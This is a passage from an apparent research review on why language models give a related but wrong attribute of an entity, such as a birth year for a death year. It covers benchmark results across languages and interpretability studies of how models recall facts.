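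In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) prompted 20 models to list every fact they could about an entity as triples, rather than answer set questions. Another model then checked a sample of the triples against Wikipedia and web pages. The sources contradicted 11.5 per cent of the sampled triples, with rates ranging from 3.1 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 25.3 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. Contradictions were most frequent for an entity's type and location, followed by dates of birth and death, and then by country, nationality and place of birth.

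These are the relations in which related-attribute errors should turn up. They are also among the relations that models state most often, so a long list of wrong birth dates doesn't mean that models are especially bad at them. The examples that Giordano and Razniewski print look more like near misses. One model had the cinematographer Robbie Ryan born in 1977 instead of 1970. Another had Mikhail Pashnin born on 11 May 1986 instead of 11 May 1989, and since it got the day and month right, it hasn't mixed up two events. Giordano and Razniewski didn't count how many of the wrong dates matched another event in the person's life, but someone could do so using the judged triples they released.

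Two other studies have an error category for a true value given for the wrong relation. In *Kastor* (2025), Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues trained a small, 140-million-parameter model to read the opening of a person's Wikipedia article and write out the person's names and dates of birth and death. One of their error types, *wrong value*, covers output that appears in the text but belongs to a different relation. For example, a model asked for the alias of the French rapper Laylow gave his birth name, Jeremy Larroux.

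How often this happened depended heavily on the training examples. Ringwald and colleagues trained one version only on people whose records fitted a fixed template, and others on people with whatever facts their text supported. On the same 600 biographies, the first version produced 198 false triples on average, most of them with wrong values, while the others produced 27 and 33. A model that has only seen complete records seems to learn that it must fill every slot, so when the text gives no alias, it uses whatever name is available. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD could learn something similar if every training question has an answer in its passage.

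Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave nine open models the triples themselves and asked for a sentence expressing them in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers. An AI judge found the right entities linked by the wrong relation in about 1 per cent of outputs from the largest models, about 2 per cent from medium-sized ones and 4 to 6 per cent from the smallest. A second judge gave similar rates.

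The model already had the relation in front of it, so these errors involve neither reading a paragraph nor recalling a fact. Some are very mild. For example, one model changed "has the field neurology" to "is a neurologist", and this counted as an error. Still, the rates suggest that when the facts are laid out clearly, it is mostly small models that confuse relations.

### Accepting false statements in Korean and Japanese

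Changing the language could also make a model less able to notice that an answer is wrong. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWORD* by asking five models whether statements in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese were true or false. They made four false versions of each of 500 Wikidata triples by replacing the subject or the object. Two of the replacements were random, and two were more closely related to the original. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned all the triples into sentences.

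The table gives some of the results as percentages. Its false statements replace the correct object with a related one, which makes them the type closest to a related-attribute error.

| Model | True accepted, English | False rejected, English | True accepted, Korean | False rejected, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 80.1 | 76.4 | 88.4 | 29.8 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79.2 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 54.8 |
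| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 87.6 | 67.2 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0 | 72.2 | 21.6 | 79.4 |

LLaMA mostly just answered "true" in Korean, so it did better on true statements than it did in English. But it also accepted about 70 per cent of the false Korean statements, against 24 per cent of the false English ones. In Japanese it accepted 77 per cent of the false statements. Qwen3 14B rejected most Korean statements, including nearly four in five of the true ones. Only Gemini told true from false about as well in Korean as in English, and it had the advantage of having written the sentences.

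LLaMA 3.1's lack of official support for Korean and Japanese probably explains a good part of its drop. Park and colleagues object that Mistral Nemo, which they say is advertised as supporting both languages, has the same weakness, but its drop is much smaller.

Surprisingly, in 59 of 80 comparisons, models were no worse, and often better, at rejecting the plausible false statements than the random ones. Park and colleagues suggest that models depend on how familiar a combination of entities is, and behave erratically when the combination is nonsense.

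SWORD doesn't test the birth-year error. Its false statements replace an entity with a different one, which need not be another attribute of the same subject. Its triples also needed labels in all eight languages, which probably excludes dates. But it shows why a correct answer in Korean can be weak evidence that a model knows the fact in Korean. A model that would accept nearly any statement can't detect its own mistake when it confuses two attributes.

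### When models answer from memory despite having a text

Open-book errors could still come from memory if models ignored the text they were given. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested three current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared their names with 995 celebrities. The models had to give each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only the text, or choose "cannot determine". Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for instance by making the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg, and others left out all four details. Each text also appeared with control names, including invented ones.

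The models recognised between 93 and 99 per cent of the celebrities from their names alone. In the standard tests, no model gave the remembered answer when the text contradicted it. When the text left the information out, Claude and Gemini still gave no remembered occupation, age or country, but GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the remembered occupation in 17.0 per cent of cases, the age bracket in 14.9 per cent and the country in 6.8 per cent. For instance, it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer when given a text about long walks and a vegetable garden. It never did this with invented names.

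Of the 359 labels it supplied this way, 354 were true of the celebrity, so a test that only compared answers with Wikidata would have counted them as correct. Instructions that promised a bonus for every definite answer raised the rate for occupations from 17.0 to 29.3 per cent, and a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name cut it to zero.

So if a model like these gives the birth year instead of the death year when both are in the text, a false memory is an unlikely cause. Wang and Song worked only in English and used fixed lists of labels, and less capable models may behave differently. Kochelka and colleagues gave Llama 4 Scout a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and it wrote the true year, 1620, despite instructions to preserve every value. That was an exception, since across their nine models, false input lowered the rating for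 sticking to the input by only 0.05 on a five-point scale.

### A test that separates the causes

Asking a question with and without its text can already separate some errors of reading from errors of recall. The hard case is a model that gives the birth year both times. Changing the dates in the text helps to resolve it, and Petliura will do as an example, provided the question uses his full name:

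1. Ask in English when Symon Petliura died, with the original text (1879–1926).
2. Ask the same question with no text.
3. Ask it with the two dates swapped, so that the text has him born in 1926 and dead in 1879.
4. Ask it with new, plausible years, such as 1881–1931.
5. Repeat all of this with the question in Chinese.

The table shows the answers to expect from models that work in different ways. "Any" means that a model with that behaviour could give any answer without a text.

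| What the model does | Original text | No text | Dates swapped | New years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the text correctly | 1926 | any | 1879 | 1931 |
| Relies on a correct memory | 1926 | 1926 | 1926 | 1926 |
| Relies on a false memory | 1879 | 1879 | 1879 | 1879 |
| Takes the first year after the name | 1879 | any | 1926 | 1881 |
| Takes "die" to mean "be born" | 1879 | 1879 | 1926 | 1881 |
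| Takes the later year | 1926 | any | 1926 | 1931 |

With the original text, three of these models give the right answer, but only one is reading properly. The other two answer wrongly when the dates are swapped. Because the years are also new, their wrong answers differ. A model relying on memory will still answer 1926, and a model that takes the later year will answer 1931.

The new years are also needed because the swapped text has a man dying 47 years before his birth, and a model may correct the error. Llama 4 Scout did this in the study by Kochelka and colleagues, when it refused to date an album by the singer Karel Kryl to 1848 because he hadn't been born yet. A model could therefore answer 1926 to the swapped text just by reasoning that people die after they are born, with no memory of Petliura.

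A model that takes the first year in the text and a model that misunderstands "die" will both answer 1879 when the text gives Petliura's birth year first. Without a text, the model that misunderstands "die" should still answer 1879, if it remembers his birth year. A more reliable check is to put the death first in the text: "Petliura died in 1926. He was born in 1879." The model that takes the first year will then be right, while the one that misunderstands the question will still answer 1879.

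The Chinese version shows whether the change of language causes the error. Suppose a model reads the text correctly when asked in English but takes the first year when asked in Chinese. It can evidently read the text, so the problem is understanding the Chinese question. Asking in Chinese when he was born would help confirm this. If the model answers 1879 to both Chinese questions, it isn't distinguishing 去世 from 出生 ("be born"). If it is right in both languages with the text but wrong in Chinese without it, the problem is recall in Chinese. If it makes the same mistake in both languages under every condition, the change of language probably isn't the cause. How a model chooses between two attributes it remembers is a separate question that requires examining the model's internals.

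For XLM-K and its control, the version without a text has to be a cloze prompt, "Symon Petliura died in ___". Both models can only mark words in a text, so they can't answer 1926 when the text contains only the new years. Only the text with the swapped dates could show a memory of his death.

A better test of Jiang and colleagues' explanation would use Wang and Song's invented names. If XLM-K still beats the control on biographies of people who don't exist, its lead can't come from facts it learned about them. If it leads only when the names are real, the case for stored knowledge becomes much stronger.

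One biography is weak evidence, since a model choosing at random between two dates is right half the time. Over 400 biographies, random choice would score 50 per cent, plus or minus about 5 points, so a score of 60 or more would be hard to attribute to chance. The sample should also include biographies that mention the death before the birth, because otherwise a model that always picks the second date would appear to be reading correctly.

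## How does a model pick one attribute out of the many it holds about an entity?

To answer "When did Roosevelt die?" from memory, a model has to retrieve facts about him and then select the date of his death. Researchers study this by recording what happens inside a model as it answers and by switching off parts of it. Most of this work uses short English prompts and generative models that are small by today's standards.

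In a generative model, each layer that revises the tokens' vectors has two parts. *Attention* copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, through a number of separate units called heads. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

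The model predicts the first word of its answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", that is the vector at "of", so information about both the building and the relation has to reach that position before the model can answer "Italy".

### Three steps from question to answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in two early models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They describe three steps:

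1. *Subject enrichment*: in the early layers, the MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last token of its name.
2. *Relation propagation*: attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. *Attribute extraction*: in later layers, attention at the last token draws the attribute that matches the relation out of the subject's vector.

In the Colosseum prompt, the name comes before the relation. A generative model uses only earlier tokens, so the enrichment can't depend on the relation.

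To test the first step, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that reads a model's intermediate layers as if they were its output. They took the 50 highest-ranked words for each subject and measured what share of them occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. For Joe Montana, the American football player, the words included "quarterback", "NFL" and "retired". The share came close to 50 per cent in the later layers, compared with about 4 per cent for the vectors that GPT-2 starts from. Cancelling the early MLPs' contribution lowered the share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention's lowered it by less than 30 per cent.

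In one experiment, researchers stopped the prompt's last token from attending to other parts of the prompt, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's name cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent, and blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45 per cent. The relation's words mattered in earlier layers than the name did, so the relation seems to reach the last token first.

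For the third step, they checked which word each layer's attention promoted most at the last token. For 68.2 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, this was the model's eventual answer in at least one layer, compared with 31.3 per cent for the MLPs. Blocking attention to the subject's name reduced attention's figure to 30.2 per cent. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model therefore can't simply be giving the subject's most prominent attribute, and the relation must play a large part in selecting the answer.

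Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the models answered correctly, so they had no errors to examine. Their GPT-2 set has 1,209 prompts and is probably the one in which Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 answers relied on shortcuts. If so, the model guessed some of these answers rather than recalling them.

The three steps also fit some models better than others. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLPs are key in GPT-type models, but attention matters more in Qwen-type models. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) describes the smallest sets of layers that still let a model answer correctly. The layers in a set are often not next to each other, and for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", two different sets were each sufficient. A fault in one layer therefore needn't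 cause an error, because the model may be able to retrieve the same attribute through other layers.

### The right answer gets support from two sides

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined the extraction step more closely, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations. Since every part of a layer adds to the same vector, they could calculate how much each part raises the score of each possible next word. They found four kinds of contribution:

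- *Subject heads* attend to the subject and promote its attributes. For the Colosseum, one promotes both "Italy" and "Rome".
- *Relation heads* attend to the relation's words and promote values that fit them, such as a whole range of countries.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both.
- *MLPs* at the last token also promote values that fit the relation.

The model picks "Italy" because it is both an attribute of the Colosseum and a country. Subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the right answer's score, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary. For example, they call a head a subject head if it draws more than ten times as much support for the answer from the subject as from the relation.

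Subject heads promote much the same attributes regardless of the question. When the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from, one head still promoted "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues say these heads "misfire". Another head promoted "Jordan" and "Nile" for him, apparently because of his surname.

Related attributes can therefore rank close behind the right answer. For a prompt about the country of the Eiffel Tower, the top three words were France, Belgium and Paris. For the Colosseum they were Italy, Albania and Rome. In both cases the second word is the wrong country and the third is the city where the landmark stands. BERT ranked Manila above the Philippines for *The Sharon Cuneta Show*, which seems to show the same competition between attributes, with the city ranked first this time. However, BERT is an encoder, and its prompt didn't specify that the answer should be a country.

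The relative importance of the relation heads and the subject heads depends on the question. Removing the direct contribution of the relation heads raised the loss on country prompts by 710 per cent, while removing that of the subject heads raised it by 250 per cent. On prompts about which league an athlete plays in, removing the subject heads' contribution raised the loss more (170 per cent against 97). A weak relation signal should therefore hurt recall more on some questions than on others.

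These are near misses, since Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten words, and it usually came first. They also avoided prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", which both "Paris" and "France" complete correctly. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one relation head favoured the particular athlete's sport, because information about the athlete had already moved onto the relation's words. The four kinds of contribution may be less distinct in even larger models.

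### An invented example of the wrong attribute winning

Under the additive account, a related attribute could outscore the one the question asks for. **All the scores in this table are invented.** They assume that the model links Florence more strongly to Tuscany than to Italy, and Roosevelt more strongly to his birth year than to his death year.

| Question | Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total | Total with the relation at a quarter of its strength |
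|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which country is Florence? | Italy | 3 | 3 | **6** | 3.75 |
| | Tuscany | 4 | 0 | 4 | **4** |
| | Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| In what year did Roosevelt die? | 1945 | 3 | 4 | **7** | 4 |
| | 1882 | 4 | 2 | 6 | **4.5** |
| | 1950 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

At full strength, the relation signal outweighs the entity's stronger links to other attributes, and both answers are right. At a quarter of that strength, the region scores higher than the country, and the birth year (1882) scores higher than the death year (1945). Probabilities grow exponentially with these scores, so even a lead of 0.5 makes 1882 about 1.6 times as likely as 1945. The relation signal might be weak because the relation is rare or the wording is unusual, and it seems to be weaker in prompts that are not in English.

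A component that promotes countries separates Italy from Tuscany, whatever the subject, but one that promotes years can't separate 1945 from 1882, since people died in both. In the table, each year gets two points from the relation for being a year, and 1945 gets two more for being the year this person died. Those extra two points have to come from components that combine the relation with the subject, such as mixed heads.

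Birth and death years should therefore be easier to confuse than a region and a country. If the model registers "what year" but not "die", 1945 scores 5 and 1882 scores 6. The model would then give the year of the wrong event in the right person's life, as XLM-K's control did when it read about Petliura.

### How models represent birth and death years

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) examines how several models, including Llama 2, represent years. Heinzerling and Inui asked the models for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and recorded the vector at the end of each name, about a third of the way through the layers. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, each of these vectors has 5,120 numbers, but seven directions in that space were enough to predict 91 per cent of the variation in the years the model gave.

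They then pushed the vectors along these directions while the model was answering. The unaltered model answered 1902 when asked when the philosopher Karl Popper was born. As they pushed harder along one direction, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and then 2012. They measured the effect with a rank correlation, which is 1 if a stronger push always gives a later year. The correlation averaged 0.84 over 100 people who had not been used to find the directions.

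Pushing along a birth-year direction also changed the death year the model gave, with a correlation of 0.68. Other pairs of properties affected each other too. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average effect was 0.85 on the targeted property and 0.58 on the others. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model uses much the same directions for all kinds of numbers, while the larger one has more directions specific to each property.

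Heinzerling and Inui point out that a shift in the death year isn't necessarily a fault, because the two years are related. A model that moved Popper's birth to 2012 and still had him die in 1994 would contradict itself. The result suggests that models don't store the two years as independent entries, and that the two may share something like the period in which the person lived. Heinzerling and Inui made these changes themselves, so their experiment doesn't tell us how often a model confuses the two years on its own.

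The overlap between attributes isn't equal in both directions. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar predictor, called a probe, to each of three attributes: year of birth, year of death and the year a person's career began. They tested the probes on 402 people. The career-start probe predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did.

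Takagi and colleagues also checked what the birth-year and career-start probes pick up once the real relationship between the two years is removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the career-start probe's correlation was still above 0.4 with birth years but below 0.2 with career starts, while the birth-year probe mostly followed birth years. They conclude that models encode birth years more strongly, and that less common attributes get mixed up with birth years.

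This gives some indirect support to the invented scores for 1882 and 1945, because that closer analysis compared birth years with career starts rather than with death years. A probe can also detect information in a vector that the model doesn't use. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) partly answers that objection with evidence that models use such directions when they compare two people's birth or death years.

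Overlapping representations may also separate before the model answers. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that across the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the representations of correlated attributes become more alike in the intermediate layers and distinct again later. If birth and death years behave the same way, the model would be most likely to confuse them when it extracts the year too early.

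### Does each relation have its own signal?

If a weak relation signal causes the error, it matters how distinct the signals for similar relations are. One way to study this is to approximate a relation by a single linear map, which turns the subject's vector s into an approximate vector for the object:

object ≈ W·s + b

Each relation has one weight matrix W and one vector b, which are used for every subject. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that this kind of map imitates a model well for some relations and badly for others. For the chief executives of companies, no such map reproduced more than 6 per cent of GPT-J's answers, although the model could name 69 of the executives.

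Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They found that the maps extract broad properties rather than particular relations. For example, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a food both extract "country of X". If years work the same way, a map for the year of death might extract something like "year of X", which wouldn't distinguish 1945 from 1882.

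Another approach is to look for *neurons*, single units in the MLPs, that respond to a relation. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 relations in two sizes of Llama 2. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about that relation from prompts about the others, and kept the top 3,000 of about 836,000 in the smaller model's MLPs. Most of these were in the middle layers.

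They then switched off a relation's 3,000 neurons and asked 50 questions about that relation with new subjects. Accuracy fell markedly for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Accuracy fell to zero in only one case, when the larger model was asked which country a landmark is in, so no single group of neurons seems to carry the whole signal for a relation.

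Similar relations shared many neurons. The sets for a person's mother and father had 2,053 in common, whereas two random sets would share about 11. Some of this overlap is probably because the questions about mothers and fathers were largely about the same people. Switching off the neurons for fathers also made answers about mothers worse.

The landmark result comes closest to showing a confusion between a region and a country. When Liu and colleagues switched off the neurons for a landmark's country, the smaller model got better at naming the landmark's continent, as one would expect if the country and continent signals had been competing. The larger model got worse at naming the continent. With only 50 questions per relation, a small improvement can come down to one or two answers, so this is weak evidence of competition.

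Liu and colleagues found the neurons with English prompts, but switching them off also lowered accuracy in nearly every case when the questions were in German, Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese. The languages therefore seem to share part of the relation signal. The study's 12 relations don't include birth or death years.

### Which studies observed the error?

None of the studies described so far in this section recorded a model replacing one attribute of an entity with another. Geva and colleagues left out wrong answers, Chughtai and colleagues found related attributes ranked just below the right one, and Liu and colleagues reported how many answers were wrong but not what they were. The studies of numbers show that a model's representations of two years can overlap, which could explain why a model would confuse them, but they don't show this happening.

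In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) deliberately made four models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters each, give the wrong attribute of the right entity. He took the vector at the last token of a prompt asking for the language of Japan and put it in the same position, at the same layer, in a prompt asking for the capital of France. At the most effective layer in each model, the model gave answers like "French" 79 to 86 per cent of the time and copied the first prompt's answer ("Japanese" in this example) at most 11 per cent of the time. The vector had changed the relation from capital to language and left France as the subject, rather than carrying over a finished answer.

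He also found that the relation starts to determine the output well before the subject does. The gap was 10 to 16 layers under his main criterion and ranged from 4 to 20 under stricter or looser ones. The relation came first every time, which agrees with what Geva and colleagues found. A model could thus settle on the wrong relation early, complete the remaining steps correctly, and end with a related-attribute error. The experiment shows that a wrong relation signal is enough to cause such an error, but it does not measure how often the signal goes wrong by itself.

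Errors of this kind arose spontaneously in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, where Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained very small single-layer models on made-up facts. The facts covered 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, and all were random, so the models could only memorise them. With long enough vectors, the models learned to store each subject as a sum of its attributes. A different linear map for each relation could recover the matching attribute from the sum, and the MLP used the relation in the question to select that attribute.

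To show that the MLP selects attributes and doesn't memorise them, Ravfogel and colleagues froze its weights and gave it subjects with entirely new facts, encoded in the same way. It answered many of the questions correctly.

They then made the vectors too short to store each attribute separately. With 16 relations and 4,096 possible values for each, a subject's facts amount to 16 × 12 = 192 bits of information. The last column of the table gives the proportion of wrong answers that were another attribute of the right subject.

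| Numbers in each vector | Correct answers (%) | Errors giving another attribute of the right subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 41 |
| 24 | 6 | 78 |
| 32 | 13 | 81 |
| 48 | 59 | 84 |
| 64 | 99 | 70 |

A wrong answer chosen at random would be another attribute of the right subject only 0.37 per cent of the time. With 48 numbers, the model on average assigned 36 per cent of the probability to the correct answer and 34 per cent to the subject's other 15 attributes combined. When the model was wrong, the correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096.

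The type of error depended on how the model stored its facts. When Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, the model had to memorise the facts in its other weights. At a similar accuracy, 55 per cent, only 39 per cent of its errors were other attributes of the right subject.

All 16 relations drew on the same pool of values, so the type of an answer could not help the model choose. This imitates birth and death years reasonably well, since both are years, but it imitates regions and countries poorly. Real models are also far larger and learn facts that follow patterns. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues used linear maps to recover many attributes from a subject's vector, as their theory predicts, but they did not test whether those models make the same errors.

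The researchers compare their result to factual mistakes in real models, such as giving one capital city for another. That is a different error, because the answer fits the relation but belongs to the wrong subject. The closest equivalent in their small model was giving the answer for a subject with a similar vector, which made up only about 3 per cent of the errors when the vectors had 24 to 64 numbers.

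## Where inside the model does an answer go wrong when the language changes?

When Wang and colleagues asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it answered 多伦多 (Toronto). The model has the fact, since it can name Ottawa when the question is in English. Its Chinese answer is a related-attribute error, because Toronto is Canada's largest city and a provincial capital.

Studies of English recall find that a model gathers facts about the subject, passes information about the relation to the last token, and then extracts the matching attribute. For a Chinese question, it has to do all this and also write the answer in Chinese. Three studies have looked at how this works, and two seem to disagree about where it fails. Wang and colleagues place the failure in the last few layers, but *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that most errors begin earlier.

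### Reading a layer and swapping a layer

At the end of its run, a generative model multiplies the vector at the last token by a large table of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* does the same with the vector from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the vector after the chosen layer, norm rescales it, W is the model's own output table, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranking of possible next tokens, as if the model had to answer after that layer. For a Chinese question, the top token might be a meaningless fragment after layer 5, "Ottawa" after layer 25 and a Chinese character after the last layer.

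The output table is trained to fit the last layer, so readings from early layers can be nonsense, and Lu and colleagues doubt their reliability. The lens also reads one token at a time, which is awkward for names that span several tokens. A high rank for "Ottawa" shows only that the vector points towards that word, not that later layers use it.

*Activation patching* tests what information later layers use. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save a vector, such as the one at the last token after layer 20. They then run a different prompt, insert the saved vector at the same position and layer, and let the model finish. If the answer changes, the saved vector carried information that affects the answer. Repeating this at every layer shows at which layer that information appears.

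### What English can lend to other languages

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, patched vectors from English prompts into prompts in ten other languages. They tested XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5, which, unlike the other two, processes the prompt with a separate encoder before generating text.

In one experiment, the two prompts had the same subject but different relations. For example, the vector from "France's capital is" was inserted into the Spanish prompt "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). With vectors from the middle layers, the generative models often answered with the capital's Spanish name, "París". The vector had changed the relation but not the output language.

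In another experiment, the relation was the same but the subjects differed. The vector from "France's capital is" went into "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"). With vectors from suitable layers, the model often answered with the English spelling "Berlin" instead of the Spanish "Berlín". This time the vector carried the output language too, but not yet a finished answer, which would have been Paris.

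The table shows how often each result occurred in EuroLLM, as a percentage of the pairs tested.

| Language of the receiving prompt | English prompt's relation, answer in the other language ("París") | Other prompt's subject, answer in English ("Berlin") |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| Russian | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Arabic | 52.8 | 65.7 |
| Spanish | 41.7 | 34.2 |
| Vietnamese | 3.9 | 16.1 |

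In the generative models, the relation seems to reach the last token first, followed by the output language, and only then does the model extract the answer from the subject's vector. An instruction the model formed while reading English works on a subject it read in Korean. Fierro and colleagues conclude that gathering facts about the subject is largely independent of language, while extracting the answer depends on it. In English, as in GPT-2, attention did most of the extraction, but in most other languages the late MLPs did much of it.

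For some languages, the English vector for the same relation made the right answer more likely than the prompt's own vector did. This suggests that the relation signal is weaker in those languages, which could let a related attribute outscore the right one.

The study can't show that this happens, because it includes only facts that the models recalled correctly. For EuroLLM, these numbered 1,790 in Arabic, 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese. The order of events may also be specific to generative models, since in mT5 the relation and the language seemed to arrive at about the same time.

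### Ottawa in the middle, Toronto at the end

Wang and colleagues examined the errors LLaMA2 and BLOOM-560M made on KLAR. After every layer, they used the logit lens to find the rank of the right answer, both in the language of the question and in English.

When LLaMA2 answered correctly, both versions of the answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 12 of 32. At layer 28, the English version began to fall while the other kept rising. In BLOOM, which has 24 layers, the same two changes came at about layers 15 and 19.

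For the same question in English and another language, the models' internal vectors at the last token became similar in the middle layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that they point the same way), and then diverged. The researchers also compared questions about different facts to find out what the vectors had in common. From about layer 9, vectors for different relations were less alike, while vectors for the same relation but different answers stayed similar for several more layers. The models thus seem to have identified the relation before the answer, as in the patching experiments.

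In LLaMA2, the favoured words in the middle and upper layers were mostly English whatever the language of the question. In BLOOM, they were a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages, probably because English made up 31 per cent of its training data, compared with 90 per cent of LLaMA2's.

To study the errors, Wang and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. On average, the right answer climbed as usual through the middle layers, but a wrong answer in the language of the question overtook it in the last layers. In the Canada example, "Ottawa" led in the middle layers, but the model's output was 多伦多 (Toronto).

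There is good evidence that the final layers can spoil an answer, but they may not be the only cause. The rankings track the wrong answer only in the language of the question, so in the middle layers the English word "Toronto" could have been just behind "Ottawa", as related attributes were in Chughtai and colleagues' English prompts. A small disturbance would then be enough to reverse them. Spelling may also play a part, because a model that writes one token at a time has more or less chosen the city once it has written the first character. Ottawa in Chinese is 渥太华, which begins with a rare character, while Toronto is 多伦多, which begins with one of the most common.

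Wang and colleagues plot rankings for individual errors only on questions about capitals, where a country's other large cities are obvious wrong answers. A few of the questions are also doubtful. One asks for the capital of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam but the government sits in The Hague, and another asks for the capital of Medina, which is itself a city. Most importantly, the average rankings don't show how many errors followed the pattern, and the study doesn't report that share.

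### Most errors came earlier in a smaller model

Lu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 477 facts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The facts covered ten relations, such as a country's currency and a musician's instrument. Each prompt was an unfinished sentence like "The main religion in Thailand is", with no solved examples before it.

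The model correctly completed 21.3 per cent of the 2,385 prompts in the five other languages. For each of the 1,877 errors, Lu and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the right English answer ranked first at layer 21 of 28. It did in 407 cases (21.7 per cent), so these answers went wrong in the later layers. In the other 1,470 cases (78.3 per cent), the right English answer did not rank first at that layer.

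Late failures were clearest in Chinese. For 18 per cent of the Chinese test prompts, the right English answer ranked first at layer 21, but the model gave the right Chinese answer in none of these cases. In French, it gave the right answer in 72 per cent of such cases.

For the earlier failures, Lu and colleagues checked whether the relation had reached the last token, which they counted as true if an English word for it, such as "religion" or a synonym, ranked first there. At layer 16, this was the case for 43.3 per cent of English prompts and 32.7 per cent of prompts in other languages. The gap suggests a weaker relation signal outside English, but it is much smaller than the gap in accuracy. The model also answered 61 per cent of English prompts correctly, more than the 43.3 per cent that passed this test, so it can evidently answer without passing it.

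Lu and colleagues identified the five attention heads that mattered most for recalling each relation in English, then switched them off during prompts in other languages. Accuracy fell sharply on prompts the model had answered correctly, but almost nothing changed on those it had answered wrongly. This suggests that on the latter prompts the model had not been using the mechanism it uses to recall the fact in English.

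The 21.7 per cent is less solid than it looks, because it depends on the layer. The counts in the appendix allow the same calculation for other layers:

| Layer | Errors with the right English answer ranked first (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12.0 |
| 21 | 21.7 |
| 22 | 24.5 |
| 23 | 23.7 |
| 24 | 23.2 |
| 25 | 24.6 |
| 26 | 51.0 |
| 27 | 43.3 |

The share is steady from layer 21 to layer 25 and then doubles. Part of the jump may come from the marking, which accepts any token that appears inside the English answer, including a fragment of a word. Some answers may also appear only in late layers.

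Counting only English answers probably lowers the measured share of failures in which the model had the right answer midway through its layers. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had models translate single words and checked the intermediate layers for the right meaning in 36 languages. In Llama-3.1 8B, 48.5 per cent of the correct intermediate words were English. If Llama-3.2-3B behaves similarly on facts, it had the right answer in French or Spanish at its intermediate layers in some of its 1,470 "early" failures.

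The early group also mixes facts the model never stored, questions it misunderstood and, quite possibly, faulty prompts. The printed Japanese prompt for classifying animals means "Elephants are classified biologically", which leaves no place for the answer "mammal". The printed Spanish prompt about the *Iliad* asks in what language "Greek" was originally written, with the answer in place of the title. Lu and colleagues say they checked every translation by hand, so these mistakes may be only in the printed examples. If they are also in the test itself, some of the model's errors are not failures of recall.

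### Why the two counts of blame differ

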